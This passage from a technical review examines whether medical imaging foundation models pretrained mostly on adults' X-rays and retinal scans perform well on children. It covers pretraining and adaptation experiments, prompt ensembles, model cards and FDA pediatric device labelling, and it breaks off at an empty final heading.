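None of the experiments here changes the number of children in a foundation model's pretraining data. A direct test would replace some of the photographs of adults with photographs of children taken at the same hospital with the same cameras.

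### Chest X-rays

In the most extensive experiment on chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues found no benefit from balancing the pretraining data by race. They started with DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, and continued training it on one of two sets of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. The first set had 180,300 X-rays with the hospital's usual mix of patients. The second had 5,576 from each of five categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, White and other), 27,880 in all.

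Researchers compared encoders that had the same network, training task and random seed but were trained on different sets of X-rays. Three training tasks, two network sizes and 13 findings gave 78 pairs. The AUROC gap between racial groups did not change significantly in any pair. The gap in false-positive rate changed significantly in 15 pairs, growing in seven and shrinking in eight.

The training task made a clearer difference. Some encoders learned by matching X-rays to radiologists' reports, and others learned from the images alone or from labels. The false-positive gap differed significantly in 54 comparisons between report-trained encoders and the others, and the report-trained encoders had the smaller gap in 51 of them. They also had higher AUROCs overall. A developer might therefore reduce this gap more by changing how the encoder learns than by balancing the patients it learns from.

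The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of balance, because the balanced set is less than a sixth the size of the unbalanced one. The researchers balanced it by discarding X-rays from the larger categories, so no group had more images than before. If an encoder needs a certain number of images from a group to learn its anatomy, this design would not show the benefit of collecting more. A better test would add X-rays from the scarce groups and remove the same number from the common ones.

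These results don't conflict with the retinal study, which also found no consistent effect of ethnicity. The X-ray experiment did not vary patients' ages, so it can't show whether age matters in chest X-ray pretraining.

In an older experiment, *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) did vary age in unlabelled X-rays, but with a different kind of model. They trained anomaly detectors, which learn what healthy X-rays look like and give a high score to anything unusual. They kept the number of X-rays constant while changing the share of men and women, young and old, or Black and White patients from 0% to 100%. "Young" meant 31 or under and "old" meant 61 or over. They trained 1,560 models, with ten random seeds for each setting.

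Their main measure, subgroup AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient from the whole test population scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy patient from one group. It falls if the healthy members of that group tend to get high scores. In symbols, for group s,

subgroup AUROC = P(score of a diseased patient from any group > score of a healthy patient from s)

The measure rose almost linearly with a group's share of the training data. Going from no young patients to only young patients raised it by about 0.07 for the young, and the same shift for old patients raised it by about 0.04 for the old. The researchers could predict the result for any mixture of ages from the two extremes, with an average error of 0.006.

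Ordinary AUROC, calculated within each group, did not show this pattern. Adding more men or more old patients to the training data barely changed it or made it worse for everyone. Having few training examples from a group therefore mainly raised the abnormality scores of its healthy X-rays, which leads to more false positives at a shared threshold. In the retinal study, by contrast, the ranking of patients within each age group also changed.

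Training on equal numbers of men and women did not equalize performance. On ChestX-ray14, subgroup AUROC was 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women when each made up half of the training data. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the gap between the sexes was smallest when women made up 70% and 80% of the training data, respectively. Meissen and colleagues suggest that some groups may be harder for these models to learn, though label errors could also contribute.

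Anomaly detectors show the risk of leaving a group out of the training data, but they are a poor guide to how RETFound or RAD-DINO will behave. An anomaly detector's score comes directly from what it learned about healthy people, so it is likely to score patients from any missing group as abnormal. A foundation model has a second training stage, in which the classifier can learn from labelled images that a child's large thymus is normal.

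### Synthetic scans and OCT

Synthetic images let researchers change the mix of patients without finding new patients. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares disease classifiers pretrained on two kinds of synthetic data and then fine-tuned on real scans. One set had equal numbers from each demographic group, and the other matched the demographic mix of the real training data. Pretraining on the balanced set gave better results at every amount of real data tested.

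The order of training also mattered. With 40,000 balanced synthetic slices and 500 to 600 real ones, pretraining on the synthetic slices first gave a correlation between predictions and true diagnoses of 0.52 in the worst-off group, compared with 0.16 when the researchers mixed all the slices together (0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Balanced data may therefore help little if developers use it badly.

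*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses synthetic data to improve X-ray models. Its 66,760 real training images, all from MIMIC-CXR, include no patients under 18. Two of the test sets do, with 1,922 images from ChestX-ray14 and 1,789 from PadChest. Separate results for these patients would help show whether any benefit extends to children.

For OCT, the available experiment changes the type of image rather than the patients. *MIRAGE* (2025) compares encoders pretrained on only OCT scans, only laser photographs of the retina's surface, or both plus maps of the retinal layers. The combined data gave significantly better results, so the choice of pretraining data matters for OCT, but whether patients' ages matter is still an open question.

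### Experiments with labelled images

Research on labelled data is older and is often cited as evidence about training data in general. In 2020, Larrazabal and colleagues varied the proportion of men and women in labelled chest X-rays. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* summarises their work as showing that a model's accuracy for each sex depended directly on that sex's share of the training set.

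Later results were mixed. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* reports that the ratio of men to women had no significant effect on detecting Covid-19. In *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024), balancing the labelled images did not reduce gaps by sex and age on one collection or the gap by sex on another.

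None of this work tests pretraining. Having too few women in the labelled images can directly distort what a classifier treats as disease, whereas having too few in the pretraining data affects only the features, and adaptation can partly make up for that.

In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned foundation model encoders on labelled images from patients under 60, patients aged 60 or over, or a mixture. They kept the numbers of diseased and healthy images the same across the three training sets, then repeated the training with more diseased images.

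There was no consistently best age group. The table shows average precision for detecting enlarged hearts with EVA-X, a chest X-ray encoder:

| Labelled images with an enlarged heart | Under 60 only | 60 and over only | Mixed ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.596 | 0.643 | 0.538 |
| 500 | 0.670 | 0.655 | 0.654 |

As the number of diseased images increased, the advantage moved from older patients to younger ones. With DINOv3 and the same X-rays, it moved towards older patients instead. On retinal photographs, it moved towards older patients with both RETFound-Green and DINOv3.

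Random variation between training runs may explain some of these reversals. With 100 diseased images, the mixed group did worse than either age group alone, although we would normally expect it to fall between them. Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals account for the choice of test patients but not for this variation. Repeating each run several times would show whether the best age mix depends on the number of labels.

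## Adapting adult-pretrained models with children's images

Pretraining on adults' X-rays has usually led to better results on children's X-rays than pretraining on everyday photographs or not pretraining at all. It seems to help most when there are few labelled images of children and part of the encoder stays frozen. Adding children's images often improves results further, sometimes by a lot. It is less clear whether those images help because they show children or because they come from the same hospital as the test images.

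### Lung disease in premature babies

Bronchopulmonary dysplasia is a chronic lung disease of babies born very early. Doctors grade it about four weeks before the baby's due date, based on how much help the baby still needs to breathe. Preventive treatment works best in the first hours or days of life but can have serious side effects, so an early prediction would be useful.

In *Site-Level fine-tuning with progressive layer freezing*, Goedicke-Fritz, Bous and colleagues tried to predict the disease from chest X-rays taken within 24 hours of birth. The 163 babies each weighed less than 1,000 grams at birth and were treated at one German hospital.

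The team started with a ResNet-50 network pretrained on either the everyday photographs in ImageNet or seven public chest X-ray collections, mostly of adults. They adapted it to the babies' X-rays by full fine-tuning or by progressive freezing, which keeps the earliest layers fixed and lets the later ones change a block at a time. In some runs they trained the classifier alone first, or used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one X-ray into another and mixes the two labels in proportion.

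| Adaptation | AUROC, X-ray weights | AUROC, photograph weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive freezing | 0.775 | 0.717 | 0.058 |
| Progressive freezing, classifier first | 0.762 | 0.713 | 0.049 |
| Progressive freezing with CutMix | 0.771 | 0.712 | 0.059 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.009 |
| Full fine-tuning with CutMix | 0.755 | 0.724 | 0.031 |

The X-ray weights did better in all five comparisons, with a reported p = 0.031 for the first. Their advantage was much smaller with full fine-tuning, probably because it can retrain early layers that suit photographs better than X-rays. The starting weights matter more when those layers are frozen.

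The best model, with an AUROC of 0.783, used the X-ray weights with progressive freezing, classifier-first training, CutMix and ten extra passes through the data. The best model using the photograph weights had an AUROC of 0.752. This comparison somewhat favours the X-ray weights, because the team tried 12 training recipes with them and only five with the photograph weights.

The p-value also doesn't show how much the result would change with other babies, because it comes from six averages, each based on a different random split of the same babies. Only about 57 of the babies developed moderate or severe disease. With that many cases and an equal number of controls, the margin of error on an AUROC of 0.78 is about ±0.08, although the uncertainty is smaller for the difference between two models tested on the same babies.

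The network found predictive information in the X-rays that doctors' standard grading missed. Two radiologists and a neonatologist graded the same X-rays for respiratory distress, and their grades predicted the later disease with an AUROC of only 0.57.

This study suggests that pretraining on adult X-rays works better for newborns than pretraining on everyday photographs. It didn't test a network pretrained on children's X-rays, which might have done better than either.

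### Tuberculosis in children

In *Zero-Shot Pediatric Tuberculosis Detection in Chest X-Rays Using Self-Supervised Learning*, Capellán-Martín, Parida and colleagues (2024) compared pretraining on mostly adult X-rays with no pretraining. They pretrained on 357,286 unlabelled X-rays, 85% of them from CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, using three self-supervised methods, namely a masked autoencoder, DINO (self-distillation) and MoCo-v3 (contrastive learning). They then fine-tuned each encoder on 640 labelled X-rays of adults. They tested the encoders on 160 other adults and on 85 patients aged 0 to 18 at Children's National Hospital in Washington, 31 of whom had tuberculosis.

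| Pretraining | AUROC, adults | AUROC, children (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.852 | 0.582 (0.451–0.712) |
| MoCo-v3 | 0.959 | 0.660 (0.534–0.786) |
| DINO | 0.955 | 0.690 (0.567–0.812) |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.941 | 0.697 (0.577–0.817) |

The best pretrained model improved on the untrained starting point by 0.107 in adults and 0.115 in children, so children seem to have benefited about as much as adults. But the intervals for children are wide, and their true benefit could be much larger or close to zero.

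The network without pretraining had only 640 images to learn from, so it is a weak baseline, as in the Brazilian test of RETFound. The children's low AUROCs are not purely an effect of age, because the children came from a different hospital with different equipment. Tuberculosis is also harder to see in children because they show fewer signs of it on X-rays, and radiologists often disagree about how to read those X-rays.

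### Gains in adults that did not appear in children

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that a better encoder for adults is not always better for children, even when pretraining used no adult medical images. In their benchmark of 816,183 chest X-rays from seven collections, they compared starting weights from ImageNet, DINOv2 and DINOv3, all learned from everyday images. They fine-tuned the networks separately on each collection, so the networks for PediCXR learned from 7,728 labelled X-rays of children.

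Enlarging the images from 224 × 224 to 512 × 512 pixels and starting from DINOv3 weights gave the best results in all six adult collections. In children, the five combinations of network and starting weights had AUROCs between 0.736 and 0.741 at 512 × 512, with no significant differences. Enlarging the images to 1,024 pixels didn't improve results in children either, and it lowered one network's AUROC by 0.079.

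The encoders weren't pretrained on medical data, so an excess of adults in such data can't explain this. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that PediCXR may be too small, and that its three labels (pneumonia, bronchitis or bronchiolitis, and no finding) depend less on the tiny spots and fine boundaries for which larger images helped most in adults.

The test could also easily have missed a gain in children of the size seen in adults. With the better of the two network designs, DINOv3's AUROC advantage over ImageNet weights in adults was only 0.001 to 0.009, while the margin of error on each AUROC in children was about ±0.023.

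### Encoders pretrained on newborns

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built NeoCLIP, an encoder for X-rays of newborns' chests and abdomens, from 20,154 images of 4,629 babies in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They started with BioViL-T, the adult chest X-ray model that did worst on children under linear probing in the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues. They continued its training on newborns' images and reports, then fine-tuned it to detect 15 conditions and five medical devices, such as breathing tubes and umbilical catheters.

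For comparison, they fine-tuned the original BioViL-T and an ImageNet network on the same labelled newborn images. Averaged over the 20 labels, the AUROCs were:

| Starting encoder | Average AUROC | Conditions only | Devices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoCLIP (adults, then newborns) | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.926 |
| BioViL-T (adults) | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.814 |
| ResNet-50 (everyday photographs) | 0.775 | 0.765 | 0.804 |

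NeoCLIP beat both alternatives on every label except portal venous gas, which appeared in only 16 test images. Its lead was about twice as large for devices as for conditions. This may be partly because it learned to recognise equipment that adult patients rarely or never have, such as a catheter in the umbilical vein.

BioViL-T was only 0.007 better than the network pretrained on everyday photographs. The German team found a similarly small difference with full fine-tuning. Mahboob and colleagues also found no advantage for RETFound over ImageNet models in retinopathy of prematurity. When researchers can fine-tune a whole encoder on images of the target patients, pretraining on adult medical images seems to offer little advantage over pretraining on everyday photographs.

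NeoCLIP's larger lead is good evidence for pretraining on newborns, but NeoCLIP also had an extra stage of training on images and reports from the same hospital as the test images. A language model extracted the labels from the hospital's reports. So the extra stage could have taught NeoCLIP how this hospital's images look and how its radiologists describe them. A useful control would be to give BioViL-T the same extra training on adults' X-rays and reports from that hospital.

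Huang and colleagues also gave one version of NeoCLIP each baby's birth weight and gestational age (the length of the pregnancy). This raised its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.73 for an enlarged heart and from 0.86 to 0.94 for meconium aspiration, a breathing problem caused by inhaling the first stool. A simple formula based only on those two measurements scored 0.91 for meconium aspiration, so most of that improvement may come from the information they give about a baby's risk, rather than from better analysis of the X-ray.

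### Encoders pretrained on older children

*PedCLIP*, by Huy, Shoby and colleagues, is a broader test. They collected 404,670 X-rays of 23 body parts from 94,543 children. They built a new model and also retrained five existing image-and-text methods on this collection, then compared the retrained versions with the original adult ones. The table gives AUROCs after adaptation to three tasks: chest findings in PediCXR, heart defects on chest X-rays, and wrist fractures.

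| Method | Chest, adult | Chest, child | Heart, adult | Heart, child | Wrist, adult | Wrist, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 0.742 | 0.690 | 0.851 | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.960 |
| MedCLIP | 0.774 | 0.533 | 0.760 | 0.529 | 0.621 | 0.549 |
| MGCA | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.954 |
| Prior | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.881 | 0.892 | 0.941 | 0.945 |
| CARZero | 0.735 | 0.753 | 0.700 | 0.812 | 0.793 | 0.935 |

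The versions pretrained on children's images were better at detecting wrist fractures in four of the five methods, which is unsurprising because the adult versions were pretrained mainly on chest images. For chest findings, the child versions were better in only two methods, by 0.003 and 0.018. MedCLIP's child version performed close to chance on all three tasks, which looks more like the result of a failed training run than of a property of children's images.

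These results don't show that adults' chest images are better than children's for pretraining, because the child versions were pretrained on far fewer chest images than the size of the children's collection suggests. Chests, wrists and forearms together make up only 46% of that collection. Huy and colleagues tested how much the mix of body parts matters by pretraining one network design on all of them and again on chests only. In zero-shot use, the AUROC for heart defects was 0.502 with all the body parts and 0.593 with chests alone.

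PedCLIP has a separate sub-network for each body part, and a small network sets how much weight each one gets. It had the highest AUROC on all three tasks, but its score of 0.782 on PediCXR was only 0.008 above that of the adult version of MedCLIP, a difference that could be due to chance.

A reviewer for MICCAI, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that the paper doesn't specify whether the adult versions were all trained on the same image collection, so it's hard to separate the effect of children's images from other differences in the data. A cleaner experiment would pretrain one method on equal numbers of chest X-rays from adults and children at the same hospital.

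### Learning from children's images without diagnoses

Pretraining a model from scratch on children's images requires a very large collection. Developers can instead take an encoder pretrained on adults and continue training it on a few thousand unlabelled images of children.

Cheng, Starosolski and Subramanian (2024), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models*, did this with a network trained on 731,075 X-rays from 13 adult collections:

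1. Software finds text printed on the X-ray, such as a hospital's markers, and paints over it.
2. A small network increases the contrast in the lungs and reduces it elsewhere.
3. Software makes two altered copies of each X-ray, and contrastive training adjusts the encoder until the two copies have similar features and differ from those of other X-rays.
4. Labelled images train the network to recognise disease.

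The networks were trained on 5,641 X-rays from a private collection of children who either had Covid-19 or were healthy, then tested on other types of pneumonia in PediCXR and the Guangzhou collection. The first two result columns are for networks trained without any images from the test collections. The last column is for networks that were also trained on labelled PediCXR images.

| Training on children | AUROC, PediCXR | AUROC, Guangzhou | AUROC, PediCXR with local labels |
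|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Masked autoencoder, then labels | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Contrastive training, then labels | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Contrast enhancement, then labels | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Contrast enhancement, contrastive training, then labels | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Even the "labels only" network was trained on images from thousands of children, yet it was barely better than guessing on PediCXR. Training on children at one hospital does not ensure that a model will work on children at another.

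Age could be part of the reason, since most of the PediCXR children were under two and the private collection had a more even spread of ages. The change from Covid-19 to other kinds of pneumonia could also matter. The images looked different too. When Cheng and colleagues compared the collections by brightness and texture, the private children's collection was less similar to PediCXR than to a collection of adult images.

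Contrast enhancement alone raised the AUROC on PediCXR by 0.15, compared with 0.08 for contrastive training alone. The enhancement changes brightness and removes text but does not alter anatomy, so much of the original failure probably came from how the two hospitals produced their images.

Good results at the training hospital did not rule out poor results elsewhere. The masked autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.92 on the private collection, as high as any other method, but only 0.43 on PediCXR.

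The complete method matched the best result of ordinary training with less than a tenth of the local labels. However, the team had to manually mark the lung area on PediCXR images, some of which showed other people's hands.

An older approach changes the adults' images instead. In *TUNA-Net*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to make adults' X-rays look like children's while preserving signs of disease. A classifier could then learn from the altered images and the adults' diagnoses. To stop the network from inventing or erasing disease, they also trained it to turn each altered image back into the original.

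*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) reports that unsupervised domain adaptation recovered a substantial part of the performance lost when moving from adults to children. The adapted model reached an AUROC of 0.963 for pneumonia in children, compared with 0.981 for a classifier trained on labelled images of children. Because the method used unlabelled images from the target collection, it could have corrected for differences in cameras and contrast as well as anatomy.

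### Training across hospitals

Hospitals can also train a shared model without sharing images, through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' images and sends the changes in the weights to a central computer, which combines them into a shared model and sends it back for another round.

In *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025) simulated this with four adult collections and PediCXR, treating each as a separate hospital. The adult collections together had 398,523 X-rays, more than 40 times as many as PediCXR. The models' tasks were to detect pneumonia and to identify X-rays with no abnormality.

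| Training | Average AUROC in children | p-value against local training |
|---|---|---|
| Local (PediCXR only) | 0.767 | – |
| Federated | 0.774 | 0.242 |
| Federated, starting from DINOv2 | 0.786 | 0.031 |

The average combines different results for the two labels. Ordinary federated training raised the children's AUROC for pneumonia from 0.800 to 0.824 (p = 0.031), but their AUROC for "no finding" fell from 0.734 to 0.724, a drop that could be due to chance. This pattern would make sense if pneumonia looks similar in adults' and children's images but healthy adults and children look different.

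Starting from DINOv2 gave the best result, but the team didn't report results for a local model with the same starting weights. The improvement could therefore come from DINOv2, the adults' images or the combination. In the benchmark by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, DINOv2 made no significant difference on PediCXR.

Adaptation had a much larger effect in an October 2026 study of newborns, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. idw's German press release *KI in der Kindermedizin* (2026) describes how Vishwanatha Rao of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues adapted a model that locates the tip of a breathing tube on a chest X-ray. Models trained on adults misplaced the tip by an average of 4.30 cm in newborns, which makes them useless for patients so small. After training on newborns, the average error was 0.67 cm.

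The team used almost 3,000 X-rays from 30 intensive care units in 20 countries. They trained the model at one hospital after another, and each hospital's images stayed on site. Because the images came from so many hospitals, the model is less likely to have learned features specific to one hospital's imaging equipment, as may have happened with the private collection used by Cheng and colleagues.

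Finding a tube has a clearer right answer than diagnosing disease, and simple differences in body size could explain much of the original error. A few thousand images may help less with a disease that experts find hard to recognise.

### Better prompts instead of more training

A hospital with almost no labelled images of children may do better without training a classifier. Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Prompt* using MedImageInsight, a model that converts images and text into comparable features. Like BiomedCLIP, it can diagnose an image by matching it to typed descriptions, without further training.

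The choice of words matters a great deal. On collections similar to the model's training data, changing the prompt altered the true positive rate (sensitivity) by up to 56%. It altered the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) by up to 46%. That measure combines all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative results, and FP and FN are the numbers of false ones. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing.

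Both measures depend on the threshold, so part of the change may come from prompts that shift every patient's score rather than from better or worse ranking.

Fay and colleagues reduced this dependence on wording by combining several sets of text features and image features, which they call ensembles. The simplest way to combine K prompts is to average their features:

t̄ = (1/K) Σₖ tₖ

where tₖ is the list of features for prompt k. Each sentence has quirks of wording that affect its features, and averaging lets some of them cancel out.

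When labelled images were scarce, prompt ensembles beat both fine-tuning and linear probing, by up to 43% in MCC for adults and 35% for children. With only a few images, a linear probe can fit accidental differences between them. A prompt ensemble avoids this because it averages prompts and has no weights to learn. Its advantage should shrink as the number of labelled images grows.

Fay and colleagues also report MCC improvements of 6% by sex, 17% by age and 10% by race over linear probing. A hospital that tries this method should still check its prompts on labelled images of children, since the best wording for adults may not be the best for children.

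Sensitivity to prompts is also a reason to be careful with zero-shot results on children. Huy and colleagues reported zero-shot AUROCs on PediCXR of 0.571 for the adult version of MedCLIP and 0.513 for BiomedCLIP. In the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues, simple classifiers trained on adults reached 0.793 and 0.750 with the same two models on PediCXR. The two tests used different labels, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but such large differences suggest that the encoders contained useful information about children that the prompts did not extract.

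### What a repair reveals about the cause

If changing one part of a model makes it work for children, the fault was probably in that part. A hospital with labelled images of children can therefore learn something about the cause by trying the smallest repairs first:

| Repair that restores performance | Likely fault | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold for children | Children's scores are all too high or too low | The disease is more or less severe in these children |
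| New classifier, same encoder | The classifier used the features in a way that doesn't suit children | The classifier adjusted to the hospital rather than to age |
| Retrained encoder | The features lacked information about children, or held it in a form the classifier couldn't use | The extra training would have helped adults just as much |
| None of these | Difficult cases, wrong labels or too few children | The encoder needs more pretraining than the hospital can provide |

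Changing the decision threshold doesn't improve a model's ability to rank children with a disease above those without it. In the tuberculosis study, the masked autoencoder detected 10 of the 31 children with the disease and wrongly flagged 6 of the 54 without it. A lower threshold would find more cases, but the model's AUROC of 0.697 limits how many more it could find without adding false positives. If the scores for children with and without tuberculosis followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the cases would also flag about 54% of the children without the disease.

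Retraining can do more than adjusting the decision threshold. Capellán-Martín and colleagues cite a study by Palmer and colleagues that tested CAD4TB, a commercial tuberculosis detector, in South African children. Fine-tuning raised its AUROC from 0.58 to 0.72. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the threshold can't have been the only problem. To find out whether the classifier or the encoder was at fault, the researchers would need to retrain the classifier alone and compare the results.

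An improvement from retraining the encoder doesn't prove that its features were worse for children than for adults, since fine-tuning usually helps everyone. A fairer measure subtracts the benefit in adults:

extra encoder fault in children = (fine-tuned − linear probe, children) − (fine-tuned − linear probe, adults)

where each term is an AUROC, and each group's models learn from its own labelled images. The benchmark by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues allows a rough version of this calculation. With 512-pixel images, the best fine-tuned network beat a linear probe on a very large frozen DINOv3 encoder by 0.047 in children and by 0.031 to 0.046 in five adult collections. Freezing the encoder therefore cost children about as much as adults. The fine-tuned and frozen networks were different sizes, though, and neither had medical pretraining, so this can't show whether encoders such as RAD-DINO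 have weaker features for children.

Most of the poor performance on PediCXR may have causes outside the model. In the federated study, a network trained only on PediCXR's children had an average AUROC of 0.767, while one trained only on the adults in VinDr-CXR, also from Vietnam, reached 0.912 for the same two labels. Each network was tested on the same kind of patients it was trained on, yet the gap was 0.145. That is slightly larger than the 0.131 transfer gap that Inácio and colleagues found for RAD-DINO, which they adapted only on adults.

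Much of the gap in the benchmark may have little to do with adapting models on adult images. The children's X-rays could be harder to interpret, or their labels less reliable, since only one radiologist read each X-ray. The children's training set was also about half the size of the adults', which could explain some of the gap. Having several radiologists relabel a few hundred of the test X-rays would be an easy way to see how much the labels matter.

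Hospitals are the hardest alternative to rule out, because children's images used for a repair usually come from the hospital where the test takes place. Researchers could adapt one copy of a model on that hospital's children and another on the same number of its adults, and test both on other children there:

benefit of children's images = AUROC after training on local children − AUROC after training on local adults

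If a copy of the model adapted with a hospital's adult images did as well on children as a copy adapted with its children's images, the model needed to adapt to the hospital rather than to children, and the hospital could use its more plentiful adult images. None of the studies here made this comparison, although many general hospitals treat both adults and children and could make it with images they already have.

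## What model documents and device labels disclose about children

A hospital that wants to use an imaging model on children can learn little from the model's public documents. Developers rarely publish the ages of the patients whose images they used, and device makers rarely report whether they tested a product on children. The US regulator, the FDA, had authorised 149 AI devices for children by March 2024. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) found published evidence of testing that included children for only 28 of them.

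### Model cards

A model card is a short document in which developers describe a model's training data, performance and intended uses. Developers mostly decide what to include. The table covers RETFound's original paper, Microsoft's RAD-DINO model card, Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, and a description of Google's chest X-ray model in RSNA's *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*.

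| Model | Ages in the pretraining data | Developer's test results for children | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound | Mean 64.5 and standard deviation 13.3 for the Moorfields patients; not reported for the public images | Not reported | Developers note that most of the data came from the UK |
| RAD-DINO | Not reported | Not reported | Research only, not clinical practice |
| MedGemma 1 | Not reported | Not reported | No direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval |
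| Google's chest X-ray model | Not reported | Not reported | Outside researchers can't change the encoder |

RETFound's developers disclose the most about age, but they report a mean and a standard deviation, which can't show whether the data include any children. Brewster and colleagues had the same problem with device documents, and classed products that reported only these two figures as "unknown". A count of patients in each age band would show whether children were included.

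Microsoft warns in RAD-DINO's model card that the model may be biased towards the populations of the three countries its training images came from, but doesn't mention age as a possible source of bias. Microsoft also says that fine-tuning is usually unnecessary for good results. That advice is incomplete for children, because in the benchmark by Inácio and colleagues, RAD-DINO did much worse on children than on adults, with or without fine-tuning.

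Google names many of the public collections it used for MedGemma, including MIMIC-CXR, so readers could look up some of the patients' ages. They can't do this for the licensed private datasets Google also used. The tests under the model card's "child safety" heading cover sexual abuse and exploitation, not accuracy on children's scans. The Decoder reports that the licence bans unapproved clinical use. Google has since released MedGemma 1.5.

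Commercial products are no more open. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, most of them for imaging, and they earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. Only five of the companies disclosed where their training data came from. Academic researchers often omit patients' ages, which Erdman and colleagues found missing from 39 of the 46 conference papers they reviewed.

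### How many devices are labelled for children

A company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell diagnostic software in the US. Almost all AI devices get it through the 510(k) pathway, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The label includes an "indications for use" statement, which describes what the device is for and sometimes which patients it covers.

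The often-quoted figure that 17% of AI devices are labelled for children comes from Brewster and colleagues. More recent surveys give both similar and much lower figures. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) covers all the devices on the FDA's list in November 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers only those authorised in 2024.

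| Survey | Devices | Labelled for children |
|---|---|---|
| Brewster and colleagues | 876 | 149 (17.0%) |
| Zapotoczny and colleagues | 952 | 42 (4.4%) with specific ages under 18; another 102 (10.7%) for "all ages" or for adults and children generally |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168 | 30 (17.9%) |

The 17% and 4.4% figures differ mostly because they use different definitions of a device for children. If devices with general labels count, the 2026 survey has 144 devices for children, or 15.1%, which is close to the older figure. The lower number is more useful to a children's hospital, because a company can write "all ages" without publishing any evidence about children. None of the 102 devices with general labels listed a registered clinical trial that a reader could check for such evidence. Only five products were exclusively for children, and the first of them reached the market in 2020.

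A label that includes children is weak evidence that the device was tested on them. Of Brewster's 149 devices, 28 had reported tests that included children, 22 had been tested only on adults, and the documents for the other 99 didn't make clear whether the tests included children.

The word "pediatric" can be misleading, because the FDA's device centre applies it to anyone under 22. Zapotoczny's team found 116 AI devices whose indications included patients under 22, but 74 were for people aged 18 or over. *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices* (Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues, 2025) also found that about half of 101 high-risk devices that the FDA had reported to Congress as pediatric were labelled for patients aged 18 and over.

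These surveys can't show how many devices contain a foundation model. Zapotoczny and colleagues could not consistently determine what type of model a device used or where its training data came from. If a company built a product on an encoder like RAD-DINO, a doctor might not learn that from the label.

### How many makers report patients' ages

Erdman and colleagues cite another common figure, that the makers of 81.6% of AI devices don't report the ages of the people in their studies. It comes from a 2024 scoping review of 692 devices by Muralidharan and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine*. Brewster and colleagues found a lower share, 72.4%, among 876 devices.

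The review team and Brewster's team probably counted differently, because better reporting on newer devices is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The review's figure implies that makers reported ages for about 127 of its 692 devices, while Brewster's team found ages for 242 of 876. If both teams used the same rules, makers must have reported ages for about 115 of the 184 additional devices. That would be 63% of the additional devices, compared with 18% of the original 692.

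*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also reports a figure of 81.6%, but this is the share of 691 device summaries that left out the number of study sites and is unrelated to age. Only 31 of those summaries (4.5%) described participants' demographics.

Reporting of other characteristics seems to be improving. Almarie and colleagues found that participants' sex was reported for 43.5% of the devices authorised in 2024, and race or ethnicity for 15.5%. Muralidharan's review had found race or ethnicity reported for only 3.6% of the older devices.

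### Off-label use

Off-label use means using an authorised device on patients or for purposes that its label doesn't cover. US doctors may generally do this if they judge it will help the patient, but the manufacturer may not promote off-label use. Zapotoczny and colleagues note that medical devices for children can lag behind adult versions by up to a decade, so doctors often have to choose between an adult device and no device.

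That choice can be reasonable. An adult chest X-ray product may work well for a 15-year-old, and in a hospital without a children's radiologist it may be better than no second opinion. The same product could be much worse for a baby. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* mentions an adult-trained system that detected as few as 19% of tuberculosis cases in children.

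It is often unclear whether using a device on a child is off-label. If the label specifies adults, using the device on a three-year-old is clearly off-label, but about 60% of the indications that Zapotoczny and colleagues read didn't mention age. A doctor might take this omission as permission to use the device on children, even if the company tested it only on adults. RAD-DINO has no device label, so a hospital that used it for diagnosis would be using a research tool on patients, whatever their age.

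### Has an adult-trained model harmed a child?

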